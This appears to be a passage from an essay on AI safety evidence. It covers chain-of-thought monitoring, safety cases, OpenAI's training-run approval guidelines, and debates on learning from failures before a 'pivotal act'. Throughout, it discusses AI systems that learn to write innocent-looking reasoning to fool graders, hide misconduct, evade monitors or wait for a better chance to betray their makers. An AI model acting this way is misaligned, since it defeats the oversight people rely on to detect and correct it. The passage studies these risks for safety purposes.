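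This evidence is also easy to spoil. If training rewards an AI for reasoning that looks innocent, the AI may learn to write such reasoning whatever it is planning. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI therefore recommends that the programs that grade a model in training shouldn't see its step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also found that models become harder to monitor as their abilities grow.

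### Making a safety case

Somebody has to put all this evidence together and decide whether it is enough. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers do this with a safety case. Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe it as a report that sets out an organised argument, backed by evidence, for why a system is safe enough to use in particular conditions. (Frontier AI means the most capable general models of the day.)

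A safety case for the warehouse robot might claim that the robot is safe to work among people in one particular warehouse at walking pace. Narrower claims would support that one, such as that the robot notices anybody within two metres and can stop before it reaches them. Each would need evidence, perhaps from brake tests or a count of missed pedestrians, and a list of assumptions, such as a dry floor. If the owner moves the robot to a ship's deck, the assumption about the floor fails and the case has to be made again. Breaking the case into claims like this makes it easier to see which one has the least support.

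The main claim in a safety case for the brain scanner would be that this AI can design the scanner, with this laboratory and these supervisors, without an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. Narrower claims would include that the AI has the ability, that it has the intended goal, and that both would persist under the project's conditions. The last claim would have the least direct evidence. A safety case can't supply the missing evidence, but writing one would force the company to state what it was assuming instead. There is no settled standard for judging such a case, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as only just beginning.

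In September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

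The guidelines cover training, containment of the model and monitoring of its behaviour. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes how the approval process would work. After one team writes the safety case, someone outside that team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody answers a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. After a serious incident, researchers repeat parts of the training with something changed or removed to find out what caused the misbehaviour, and the company publishes its conclusions.

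Much of this would be useful for a pivotal act. The dissent is a good way to expose an assumption that ten separate papers share. Experiments on the causes of misconduct are better than training the misconduct away, because training can hide the misconduct and leave its triggers in place.

But the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of the finished model inside or outside the company. A training run could satisfy all of them without showing how the AI would behave on the real task. They also address a different danger. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI has introduced safety cases but can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it trains its frontier models without live internet access and relies heavily on sealed environments. This isolation can be a good argument that the training is safe, but it helps much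 less with a pivotal act, because the design has to leave the sealed environment to be useful.

Speed is also a problem. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to show it is a false alarm before they must pause the work. An hour's delay may be acceptable when the AI is confined to a sealed computer, but much less so when a laboratory has already shipped what the AI ordered.

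Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's list and thinks carrying it out in full would be a great improvement, but he doesn't think it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about the method of listing known risks and dealing with each in turn. He would also count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it or the AI gave up for tactical reasons. This would matter a great deal here, because a failed attempt may be the only warning we get from an AI that is waiting for a better opportunity.

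MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* makes a related objection to plans that rely on lists of warning signs. A list can include only the dangers that somebody thought of, and an AI that surpasses people may do things nobody could have expected. MIRI wants developers to estimate the total risk of an approach and stop if it exceeds the expected benefit. That is the right comparison, but the estimate has to include the unlisted dangers, and people who begin with very different views of how likely those are will reach very different totals.

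### The first dangerous use

Many people hope trust can build through experience, as it does with pilots and surgeons. OpenAI broadly works this way. *How we think about safety and alignment* describes tests that the company widens as its models become more capable, and its November policy requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to public use. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as confidence in safety methods grows, and companies would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The proposal leaves open who would enforce these rules.

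Real use also supplies better tests than people can invent, and people can learn from the mistakes they survive to prevent later ones. OpenAI tested a new monitor for long-running models by replaying internal incidents in which a model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be minor.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a time before AI can kill everybody and a time after. Engineers can learn from failures only in the time before, but their methods have to work in the time after. On this view, even a hundred successful rehearsals show only how the AI behaves when betrayal would fail.

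Yudkowsky accepts that researchers could try to bring about the later problems early, in safe conditions. He thinks they would have to foresee every important problem, reproduce each one in a laboratory, and find remedies that still work when the danger is real. If there were 20 such problems and the researchers had a 95% chance of success at each stage of each one, they would solve any given problem about 86% of the time, but all 20 only about 5% of the time. He also suspects that a tendency to hide misconduct will appear about midway through the sequence of problems. If so, roughly half of the problems would first appear in AIs that might already be hiding misconduct.

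Christiano replies that people can learn a great deal from experiments before the first critical try. One could extend this reply by questioning whether the 20 problems are separate. The experiments with insecure code and bad medical advice suggest that many kinds of misconduct can share a single cause. If all 20 problems had the same cause, and one remedy fixed it, the researchers' chance of success would be 86% instead of 5%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and the disagreement between the two sides depends heavily on the answer.

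A faulty AI would also have to wait for the right moment to act, and so would every faulty AI before it. If each of ten successive models had a 20% chance of acting too early, the chance that none of them revealed the problem would be only 11%. Models have already misbehaved long before they could get away with it. The attack on Hugging Face and the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra gave OpenAI a warning, and the company changed its methods.

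These warnings help only if the makers use them to find the causes of the misconduct. If they instead retrain each model until the visible misconduct stops, they may get a good AI or one that hides its faults better, and the record would improve equally in either case. The 11% figure would then also be misleading, because ten models trained by similar methods might all learn to delay their misconduct.

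Experience gained gradually can justify more trust in an AI when the last step is small. A hospital can let an AI read one more kind of scan while doctors check its work, and the next patient will be much like the last. A company designing a pivotal act can choose a design it can approach in stages, and use an AI no more capable than the job requires. It can't eliminate the last step, because a pivotal act must change something important. It can take longer over the earlier steps, but only while its competitors are willing or obliged to wait.
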